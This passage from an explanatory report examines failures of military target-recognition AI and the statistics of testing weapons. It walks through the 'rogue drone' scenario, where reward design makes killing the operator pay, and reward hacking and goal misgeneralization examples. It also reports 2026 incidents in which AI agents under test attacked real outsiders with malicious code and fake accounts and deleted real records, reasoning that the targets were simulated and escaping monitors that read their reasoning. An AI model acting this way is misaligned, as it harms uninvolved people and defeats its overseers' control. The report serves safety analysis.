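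5. If the highest percentage is above a threshold, the system reports that class. A low threshold lets through more false alarms, and a high one makes the system overlook more real targets.

The random choice in step 2 can make the test too easy. If a radar circles a parked lorry and takes an image at every degree, near-identical images end up in both the training set and the test set. The test then measures how well the network has memorised that lorry on that day.

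The percentages in step 4 can mislead too. The usual formula raises the number e (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the total for all classes. Suppose that a network knows only tanks, lorries and missile launchers:

- A tank scores 4, 2 and 1, so its "tank" percentage is e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e² + e¹) ≈ 84%.
- A farm tractor scores 1, −1 and −2, so its "tank" percentage is e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁻¹ + e⁻²) ≈ 84%.

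The tractor scores much lower than the tank on all three classes, but only the differences between the scores affect the percentages. No threshold on the percentage could separate the tractor from the tank. The network has to divide 100% among the classes it knows unless the developer adds a "none of these" option.

Software has also mislabelled objects in demonstrations. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes one from October 2020, in which a sensor company's executive showed a video of software that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. The software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

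### The tanks and the weather

The most famous example of a badly trained network is probably fiction. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to detect tanks using photographs of woods with and without hidden tanks. The network passes its first test but fails on new photographs. Someone then notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

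*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay that collects many versions of the story, shows that they differ in almost every detail. Depending on the version, the events take place in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the network recognises clouds, the time of day or differences in how a laboratory developed the film. No version can be traced to a report of the experiment.

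The story has some real research behind it. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal's team at Philco-Ford built a network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk on such a network at about that time and suggesting that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not mention any proof. The essay argues that others later retold his suggestion as fact. If the talk was about Kanal's work, Fredkin was probably wrong, because the team's image processing removed differences in overall brightness.

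The essay also argues that this kind of failure is less likely today because developers even out the brightness of their images and often start with a network already trained on a large, varied collection of photographs. These precautions should prevent the error in the story, but in radar experiments they have not been enough to stop networks from using the background.

### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

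Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into a picture of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. Since the 1990s, researchers have mostly tested software that recognizes targets in these pictures on MSTAR, a public American set of images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank. In the standard test, the software trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then labels 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now label about 99% of the test images correctly. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of the public images come from the same grassy location.

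Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blacked out the centre of every MSTAR image, including the vehicle, and trained a network on the remaining 16-pixel frame of grass. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It had first been trained on ordinary photographs, and Shaya had evened out the contrast of each image.

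A target recognition model can use the grass around a tank to identify it if each type of vehicle appears on slightly different grass. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that the contrast between vehicle and ground varied between vehicle types but was similar in the training and test images of the same type. The height and moisture of vegetation affect how the ground reflects radar. The technicians may have imaged each vehicle on its own patch of the field, but the details of how the images were collected are not public.

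Liu and colleagues built the ATRNet-STAR dataset to replace MSTAR. It has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya used it for two tests. In one, the images were split randomly into training and test sets. In the other, the training images came from sandstone and bare soil, and the test images came from a factory, a town and woodland.

| Visible part of the image | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
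|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and the ground next to it | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Part of the 63.3% may come from near-identical images of the same parked vehicle ending up in both the training and test sets after the random split. The background-only figures show how much a network can learn from the ground, but a network that sees the whole image might ignore the ground.

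The new scenes provide better evidence that networks rely on the background. Hiding most of the background in these scenes raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, so it had been leading the network to wrong answers. Accuracy was still far below the 94.7% that networks with the same restricted view achieved in the scenes they had trained on. However, about two thirds of the visible square was still ground, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fitted into a box 45 pixels wide.

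Li and colleagues measured the reliance more directly, using a method from game theory called the Shapley value. They divided each MSTAR image into the vehicle (V), its radar shadow (S) and the background (B). They then computed v, the network's score for the correct class, with different combinations of regions visible and the rest replaced by noise. The background's contribution is the average amount it adds to the score:

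φ(B) = ⅓[v(B) − v(nothing)] + ⅙[v(B,V) − v(V)] + ⅙[v(B,S) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(B,V,S) − v(V,S)]

Across eight networks, the background's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the 50% share also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the network that relied most on the grass.

Randomly varying the brightness of the background made the networks rely on it less, but the larger ones still used its texture. Training on more radar images did not solve the problem either. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which had already been trained on about 180,000 of them. With the vehicles hidden, it scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher than the network that had started with photographs. With the whole image visible, the two were about equal on MSTAR and the random split, so the usual test would not have shown the difference. The background-only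 and vehicle-only tests take two extra training runs, which a buyer could reasonably require.

### New angles and new ground

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that failed when conditions changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an oblique angle, then images from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

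The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its accuracy. Of the earlier test, Simpson said only that the program had performed well under perfect conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account does not show which change caused the errors.

Shaya tested the effect of the angle separately, using ATRNet-STAR. Networks trained at one angle labelled 83 to 89% of vehicles correctly at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

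A network trained only on radar images taken looking down at 15 degrees was right 88% of the time at that angle and 55% of the time at 30 degrees. A weapon can go from one angle to the other quickly. An aircraft flying level towards a vehicle at 3,000 metres and 50 metres per second does so in two minutes, as the horizontal distance falls from 11.2 kilometres (3,000 ÷ tan 15°) to 5.2 kilometres.

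Adding images from the missing angle for only some vehicle types can increase errors on the others. In another experiment, all 40 vehicle types had training images at 15 degrees, but only 30 also had them at 60 degrees. The network correctly labelled 9% of the 60-degree images of the other ten types, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle. It labelled 89.5% of these images as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at 60 degrees. If a developer collected new images of enemy vehicles but not of local lorries, the software might similarly become more likely to label a lorry as an enemy vehicle.

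The ground can also change a vehicle's radar image, because radar waves bounce between the two, so the same tank looks different on tarmac and on rough soil. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), Camus, Monteux and colleagues trained networks on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles and tested them on real images. Accuracy was 78% when the simulation left out these bounces, 79% with perfectly flat ground and 82 to 86% with various rough surfaces. Training on nine rough surfaces at once gave 86.5%, about as good as the best single surface, and the developer did not have to know beforehand which surface was best.

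These results are lower than the usual 99%, but in one way they are more convincing, because the training program randomised the simulated backgrounds. The networks therefore could not learn to identify a tank by the grass around it.

Simulated images still differ from real ones in ways that depend on the simulator. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) report 80.6% accuracy for networks trained on images from one simulator, 86.4% for another and 87.9% for both combined. The networks labelled 20.4% of T-72 images as the T-62, a similar tank. That mistake would not matter if the weapon were meant to attack any tank. But several armies use the T-72, so even a correct label does not show which army a tank belongs to.

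### Weather and ordinary cameras

Software that works with ordinary pictures also becomes less accurate when conditions change. Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven, a US military system that identifies objects in images, was right about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were right 84% of the time overall. The article does not give their accuracy in those conditions, so part of Maven's drop may come from images that nobody could read.

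*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of ready-made detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway, some with rain or snow. The best detector scored 29.3% on average precision, a measure that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls with false detections. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial views but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground-level views.

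The researchers conclude that developers still need military images for training. However, their test scores don't measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong target. A detector could lose points for leaving the gun barrel out of the box it drew around a tank, but not for confusing a tank with a car, because the test put all vehicles in one class.

### Camouflage, decoys and printed labels

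An opponent can also change the conditions on purpose, for example with camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its average precision was 86.6% on similar photographs but 56.8% on camouflaged vehicles. Foliage had the largest effect. Most of the pictures were close-ups with the vehicle still easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types of vehicle apart.

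The researchers then used an image-editing AI to add camouflage to copies of the training photographs. Training on these copies raised the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9%, recovering 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost. When the researchers drew black bars across the images instead, the score rose to 62.6%, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. Neither method made the detector noticeably worse on vehicles without camouflage. But the test covered only military vehicles, so it could not show whether the new training made the detector more likely to mistake a hay wagon for a tank.

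Camouflage mostly causes a weapon to overlook or mislabel a target, while a decoy gives it a false one. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes dummy tanks and mock airbases as long-established deceptions, and suggests that AI-generated pictures of rocket launchers could serve the same purpose. Such a picture might persuade analysts to send a weapon to the wrong place, but the weapon's seeker would not find a launcher there. A dummy tank can fool the seeker as well. Attacking a dummy in an empty field may only waste a weapon, but attacking one beside a house can kill people.

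Printed markings can mislead software too. Popular Science describes an experiment in which a paper label reading "iPod" made a recogniser identify an apple as an iPod. In another, a small alteration to a speed limit sign made a self-driving car accelerate far above the real limit. The article gives no success rate for either method, and neither test involved a seeker approaching at speed in changing light.

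A second sensor may expose a decoy that resembles a tank in only one way. An inflatable tank, for example, can have the right outline but no warm engine. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each classify 10% of decoys and 95% of real tanks as tanks, and the weapon attacks only if both classify the object as a tank. If their errors are independent, the weapon attacks 1% of decoys and about 90% of real tanks, but if the same decoys fool both sensors, it still attacks 10% of decoys.

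Developers also gain less from combining several networks when those networks make the same errors. When Camus and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks trained on the same simulated images, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point.

### Refusing to classify

When its confidence is low, software could leave an object unclassified and pass the decision to a person. The simplest method is to raise the minimum confidence required for a classification, but this works only if confidence is low when the answer is wrong. Simpson's program reported about 90% confidence while three quarters of its answers were wrong, so a threshold of 80% would probably have stopped few of those errors.

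Shaya proposes using the viewing angle instead, since it is available to the aircraft. The software would pass an image to an analyst if it had no training images of a candidate vehicle from a similar angle. Shaya did not test this rule, and the experiment with the ten missing types suggests a problem. If the software checked only the type it was about to report, the rule would let through the 89.5% of images that the software had assigned to types with training images at that angle. If it checked all 40 types, it would send every image from that angle to an analyst, including the 69% of images of the other 30 types that it labelled correctly. Checking only the few highest-scoring types might work better, but this would need testing to see how many errors it caught and how many correctly labelled images it sent to an analyst.

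When the recognition software gives no classification for an object, a drone with a radio link can send the image to its operator. Without a link, the drone has to break off the attack, and the developer must decide in advance what it does next.

### From the laboratory to a weapon

None of these figures is a weapon's error rate, because every image in the MSTAR test shows one of ten known vehicles and the network only has to identify which one. A weapon also has to reject everything that is not a target, like the 500 look-alikes in the earlier example.

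A real weapon might perform better than a laboratory network because it may see the target in many successive frames, search a smaller area or have better training images that its developer keeps secret. It might also perform worse. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel of the UN's disarmament research institute, who argues that a battlefield will always be more varied than the data used to build and check a system. Battlefields also change over time. Colijn and Podar give the example of soldiers whose new uniforms no longer match the training images.

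Laboratory results can suggest possible causes of an accident but cannot establish the actual one. If software was steering the Lancet drone that hit a pile of debris, the software may have followed a background texture or lost track of the vehicle as the angle changed. Investigators with the drone's camera images and a copy of the software could hide the background, change the angle and see whether the software still selected the debris.

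## Thought experiments, simulations and tests of AI agents

A weapon could also attack its own side without misidentifying it, as in the best-known story about an AI-controlled drone, in which the drone kills its operator. News outlets around the world reported this as the result of a simulation, but the officer who told the story later said no such simulation had taken place.

### The "rogue drone"

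In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the society's summary. Hamilton described a drone that earned points in a simulation for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, while a human operator had the final say over each attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator sometimes refused to approve an attack. Its trainers then took away points for that, and it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

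The Guardian picked up the story on June 1, and the Air Force denied it the next day. *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (Demarest, 2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek calling it "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the idea came from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he added, because he considered the outcome plausible without it.

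The War Zone pointed out that Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base, where Hamilton commanded a unit. But Hamilton would probably have known, and he also denied that the test took place. The story is therefore an argument about how a drone might behave, not evidence of how any drone has behaved. Readers can examine the argument's steps without a simulation.

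### How the argument works

1. A training program gives the drone points for each missile site it destroys and strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most points.
2. A human operator can forbid an attack. Each veto costs the drone the points for that site.
3. If the operator dies, the vetoes stop, so killing the operator earns more than obeying.
4. The trainers deduct points for killing the operator. Destroying the tower also stops the vetoes and carries no penalty, so the drone does that instead.

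Suppose that there are 10 sites worth 10 points each and that the operator forbids attacks on 4 of them. A drone that obeys scores 60, while one that first gets rid of the operator scores 100. A penalty of more than 40 points would make killing the operator a losing move, but the drone could still score 100 by destroying the tower. In general, removing the veto pays when:

points per target × vetoes avoided > penalty + points lost through the detour

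This works only with certain design choices, the most important being that the drone treats silence as permission. If it needs a "yes" for each attack, killing the operator or cutting the link brings its score down to zero. Hamilton gave the human the final "go/no go" but did not explain what the drone would do if it received no answer. Some designers do want silence to count as permission, so that a drone can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio, as Russia's V2U reportedly can.

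The points also have to depend on destroyed sites, whether or not the operator approved the attack. Rewarding only approved attacks would remove the incentive to kill the operator. That incentive would remain if every attack the operator had not forbidden earned points, because a dead operator cannot forbid an attack.

The scenario also assumes that the drone can fire at its own side. The War Zone asked why the designers would deduct points for this instead of preventing it, for example with a geofence, a boundary on a map that the software cannot cross. A large enough reward can outweigh a deduction, but a lock on the weapon would stop the drone from firing regardless of the reward.

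Finally, the drone has to learn that killing the operator stops the vetoes. If it learns by trial and error, the programmers must have built a simulated operator the drone can hit, and made the vetoes stop when the operator dies. If the simulator represented the operator only as a stream of yes-or-no signals, the drone could never learn this. Software with general knowledge of the world might infer it without trying it first.

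### Two ways training can go wrong

Hamilton's drone has a badly specified reward, which means it earns points for something other than what its designers want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described a real example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained software to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The software found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

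Even when the reward is correct, software can learn the wrong goal if that goal happens to match the intended one during training. It then keeps pursuing the wrong goal when the two no longer match. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained software on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the software often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still jump over the obstacles, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

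Testers have to look for these faults in different ways. The boat's score stayed high, so they would have to watch what it was doing. In CoinRun, the score would reveal the fault, but only after someone moved the coin. Similarly, a drone trained only on columns led by a tank might learn to attack whichever vehicle was in front. Testers would discover this only if they put a different vehicle there, such as an ambulance.

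### What simulation is for

Critics of autonomous weapons used Hamilton's story to argue for new international law. Wood (2023) replied in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that even a real simulation with this result would have been a reason to fix the drone, not to abandon such weapons. Testers run simulations to find dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt, and a drone that fired on its operator would fail the Pentagon's review. Wood also warned that if every reported failure leads to calls for cancellation, developers will hide them.

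Wood gives the example of six F-22 fighters that lost their navigation and fuel systems and some of their communications while crossing the International Date Line in 2007. The aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the fault. The example is a good argument for being open about failures but a weaker one for relying on tests, because tests had missed the fault before the flight.

The reply is convincing for behaviour that a simulation reveals. But in Hamilton's scenario, the trainers find and penalise one fault, and the software then develops a second. Penalising each bad action does not help with actions that the software has not yet tried. The reply also assumes that software behaves the same way in a test as in the field, which is no longer certain for some AI systems.

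### The British test of July 2026

The closest real parallel to Hamilton's drone is a software test that involved no munitions. An AI agent is a program that uses a general-purpose AI model, and tools such as a web browser, to work through a long task by itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave such agents a hacking challenge in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

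One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

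AISI knows how many times it ran its test, a count that investigators of weapons accidents seldom have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts online, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run could lead to others.

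AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute's own choices contributed. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider this soon enough as the models improved. The planners of the Crimean exercise had made a similar mistake when they closed only enough sea for a shot at a nearby drone. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by exceeding the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions.

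The behaviour began on July 25. Nobody was monitoring the agents for it as they worked, but AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Anthropic had trained the model, but AISI had set the test's limits and could have enforced them, so both bear some responsibility.

### Replaying the attack

AISI's researchers then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack with a simulated internet. The agent relied on a written summary of its earlier work, and the researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person.

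When asked directly after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it resumed the task, however, it still attacked in every observed attempt, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

The order was much more effective than the evidence, but a weapon that still fired 12% of the time after being ordered to hold fire would be unacceptable. Operators would normally put such an order in the original instructions, where it might work better.

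Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and some of its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but a human who used such assistants could have left the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". Recognition software that mislabels a tractor because of the grass around it makes a different kind of error, since neither label would help it complete a task.

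The counts of attacks are firmer evidence than the explanation, which relies heavily on text the model produced about its reasoning. That text may not show how the model actually chose its actions.

In a separate evaluation, the researchers tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the rest are Anthropic's.

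| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
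| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero, but it might have attacked if it had been better at getting past the obstacles. The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are also hard to interpret, because they may reflect better values or just a better ability to recognise a test. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its behaviour, while the newer models did so much more often.

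In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might attack less often if it thought the targets were real. Unlike a heat-seeking missile, an AI model can sometimes tell a test from real use, so its behavior in simulation is a less reliable guide to what it would do elsewhere.

### Agents that left their tests

AISI had given its agents internet access, so they did not break out of a closed environment. Anthropic had intended its own tests to be closed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents that the company disclosed on July 30 to a wrong setting in an outside partner's test environment. The company later found a fourth incident. In each, the model had internet access, although its instructions stated that it did not.

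One of these cases resembles the Harpoon strike on the *Jagvivek*. In both, the system found something that matched its target in a space that the testers wrongly believed was secure. Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. According to Anthropic, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In replays with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

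Mythos 5 caused one of the other incidents by publishing a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In July Anthropic said that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed those targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. In replays of the package incident, Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

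Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the incidents. A monitor that read the models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when their main evidence about a target was the system's own mistaken label. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour.

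### The European Commission's reported inquiries

OpenAI has also disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Record reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures had raised questions about liability, disclosure standards and containment. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month, according to Reuters (December 2026). The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

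Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to the same Next Web article. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Anthropic's incidents all occurred in the kind of evaluation it regularly runs before release.

However, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted was real. Anthropic could reply that it never meant to test the model outside a simulation. A stronger argument for the Commission is that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. The companies could still dispute whether that duty applies before a model is released.

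The Commission could not use the Act to investigate a similar failure in a weapon built only for military use, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

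## What testing can catch: statistics and range safety

In AISI's hacking test, one model broke the rules in 9 of 43 runs, which gave the researchers plenty of failures to study. Weapons testers hope to see none, but a weapon that passes every trial can still have a high failure rate. The fewer the trials, the higher that rate could be.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a weapon attacks the wrong object with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5% and call it the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For a bound of 1 in 1,000:

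- 0.999ⁿ = 0.05
- n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2, so the weapon needs 2,995 clean trials

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n when n is large. A hundred clean trials give a bound of about 3%. Ten give a bound of 26%, so they cannot rule out a failure rate of one in four. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,740 with one.

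As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains, the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a failure-free record of that length would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the weapon is safe. To calculate that chance, testers would need an estimate made before the trials, and with few or no failures the result depends heavily on that estimate.

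The weapon in the opening example, which searched among 500 look-alikes, needed a false alarm rate of about 0.04%. To demonstrate this, it would have to pass about 7,500 look-alikes without accepting one as a target. Even a much lower rate may not be enough. Scharre points out that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean hundreds of wrong hits in a campaign where weapons encountered friendly forces millions of times.

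Even if developers also count the improvement from fixing faults as evidence of reliability, testing can take too long to establish a very low failure rate. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction, 0.26% after the third and 0.08% after the sixth. The remaining faults were rarer and so took longer to find. If the trend continued, reducing the program's chance of failure in ten hours to one in a billion would mean removing 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

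### Pass marks and error records

Having few test attempts also makes it hard to judge how often a weapon hits the right target. Ukraine's Brave1 trial required at least two hits in three attempts. A drone that hits with probability p on each attempt gets three hits with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so its chance of passing is 3p² − 2p³. The table compares this rule with a stricter one.

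| Chance of a hit per attempt | Passes with 2 hits in 3 | Passes with 16 hits in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 78% | 24% |
| 90% | 97% | 96% |

Both rules let nearly all the good drones through, but only the longer test stops most of the mediocre ones. Letting developers try again after failing weakens the short test further, because a drone that hits half the time has a 75% chance of passing within two tries at the test.

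Testers also need to record which kind of error occurred. Suppose recognition software is tested on 900 tanks and 100 vans and makes ten mistakes. Its overall error rate is 1%, but if all ten mistakes were vans identified as tanks, its false alarm rate is 10%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem in self-driving cars. They found that records that combine the two kinds of error can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious.

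They also point out that when safety software makes a car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The same problem arises when an operator breaks off a drone's attack during a test. Testers must infer from the recorded data whether it would have hit a van, and their answer depends on their model of the drone's flight.

### When trials are not independent

A hundred drones with the same software will normally make the same decision about the same image. Showing all of them one picture of a tractor therefore counts as only one test of the software, although it may reveal a hardware fault, such as a loose cable, in one of them. A software fault can affect every copy of a weapon at once. Scharre contrasts this with human soldiers, thousands of whom are very unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake.

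Trials can also resemble one another because the same conditions persist from one to the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe systems that run into difficult conditions and stay in them, or whose first error corrupts their memory and causes more errors. Suppose a team runs 100 trials a day for 30 days, and a fault appears only in weather that lasts all day. For that fault, the 3,000 trials count as only 30. If no trial showed the fault, the upper bound on the share of days with it would be about 10%, instead of the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give.

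Salako and Zhao find situations in which a perfect test record justifies less confidence than one with a few failures. This is probably because isolated failures suggest that the test results are independent of each other, while a perfect record could come from a long run of easy conditions.

Developers sometimes try to make software failures independent by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the majority decide. If each version fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least two fail together is 3p² − 2p³. For versions that each fail on 0.07% of inputs, that is about 1.5 times in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran a million inputs through 27 separately written versions with that average failure rate. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, perhaps because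 programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. At 100 trials a day, 2,995 trials take 30 days, so a developer who updates the software every two weeks would never finish testing any one version.

Earlier results may still provide some evidence about the new version if assessors have good reason to believe it is no worse than the old one. Retraining makes that hard to establish. In the radar experiment described earlier, adding images of some vehicle types made the network worse at recognising others.

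### Choosing the conditions

Besides putting out decoys and other non-targets, testers need to vary the background, weather, viewing angle, jamming and radio link. Six types of object, four backgrounds, three kinds of weather, three angles, jamming on or off, and a working or lost link give 864 combinations.

Testers can save time by testing every pair of conditions together at least once. That takes at least 24 trials here, but testers can miss a fault that needs three conditions at once, such as a van on wet tarmac after the link has failed.

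Testers need to pay particular attention to what a drone does when it loses its communications link. Scharre describes three designs for this situation. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved. A "fail-dangerous" drone can also defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one can attack new targets it finds. Testers need to cut the link before lock-on, after lock-on and while an operator is sending an abort command, to check that the drone behaves as designed each time.

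Simulation can cover many more combinations than live trials. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. But a million simulated runs without a failure show only that a weapon rarely fails in the simulator. If the simulator omits the radar echo between a van and a nearby wall, more runs will not reveal a fault that depends on that echo.

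To validate a simulator, testers can use it to predict the results of live trials, including some they expect the weapon to fail. Even if the predictions are correct in all 60 of 60 trials, the simulator could still be wrong in about 5% of cases, by the 3/n rule. Simulation is therefore better for finding faults and choosing live trials than for proving that serious errors are rare.

### Barriers on the range

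Range safety measures protect people even from faults nobody has predicted. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), an advisory standard for American ranges, sets complete containment as the first goal, for malfunctioning flights as well as normal ones. If a test cannot go ahead with complete containment, the range commander may accept a limited risk, and may exceed the usual limits with a written waiver. The standard treats members of the public, who have not agreed to any risk, separately from people whose work is essential to the test.

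The standard covers missiles and rockets but not drones, for which the council published separate *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018).

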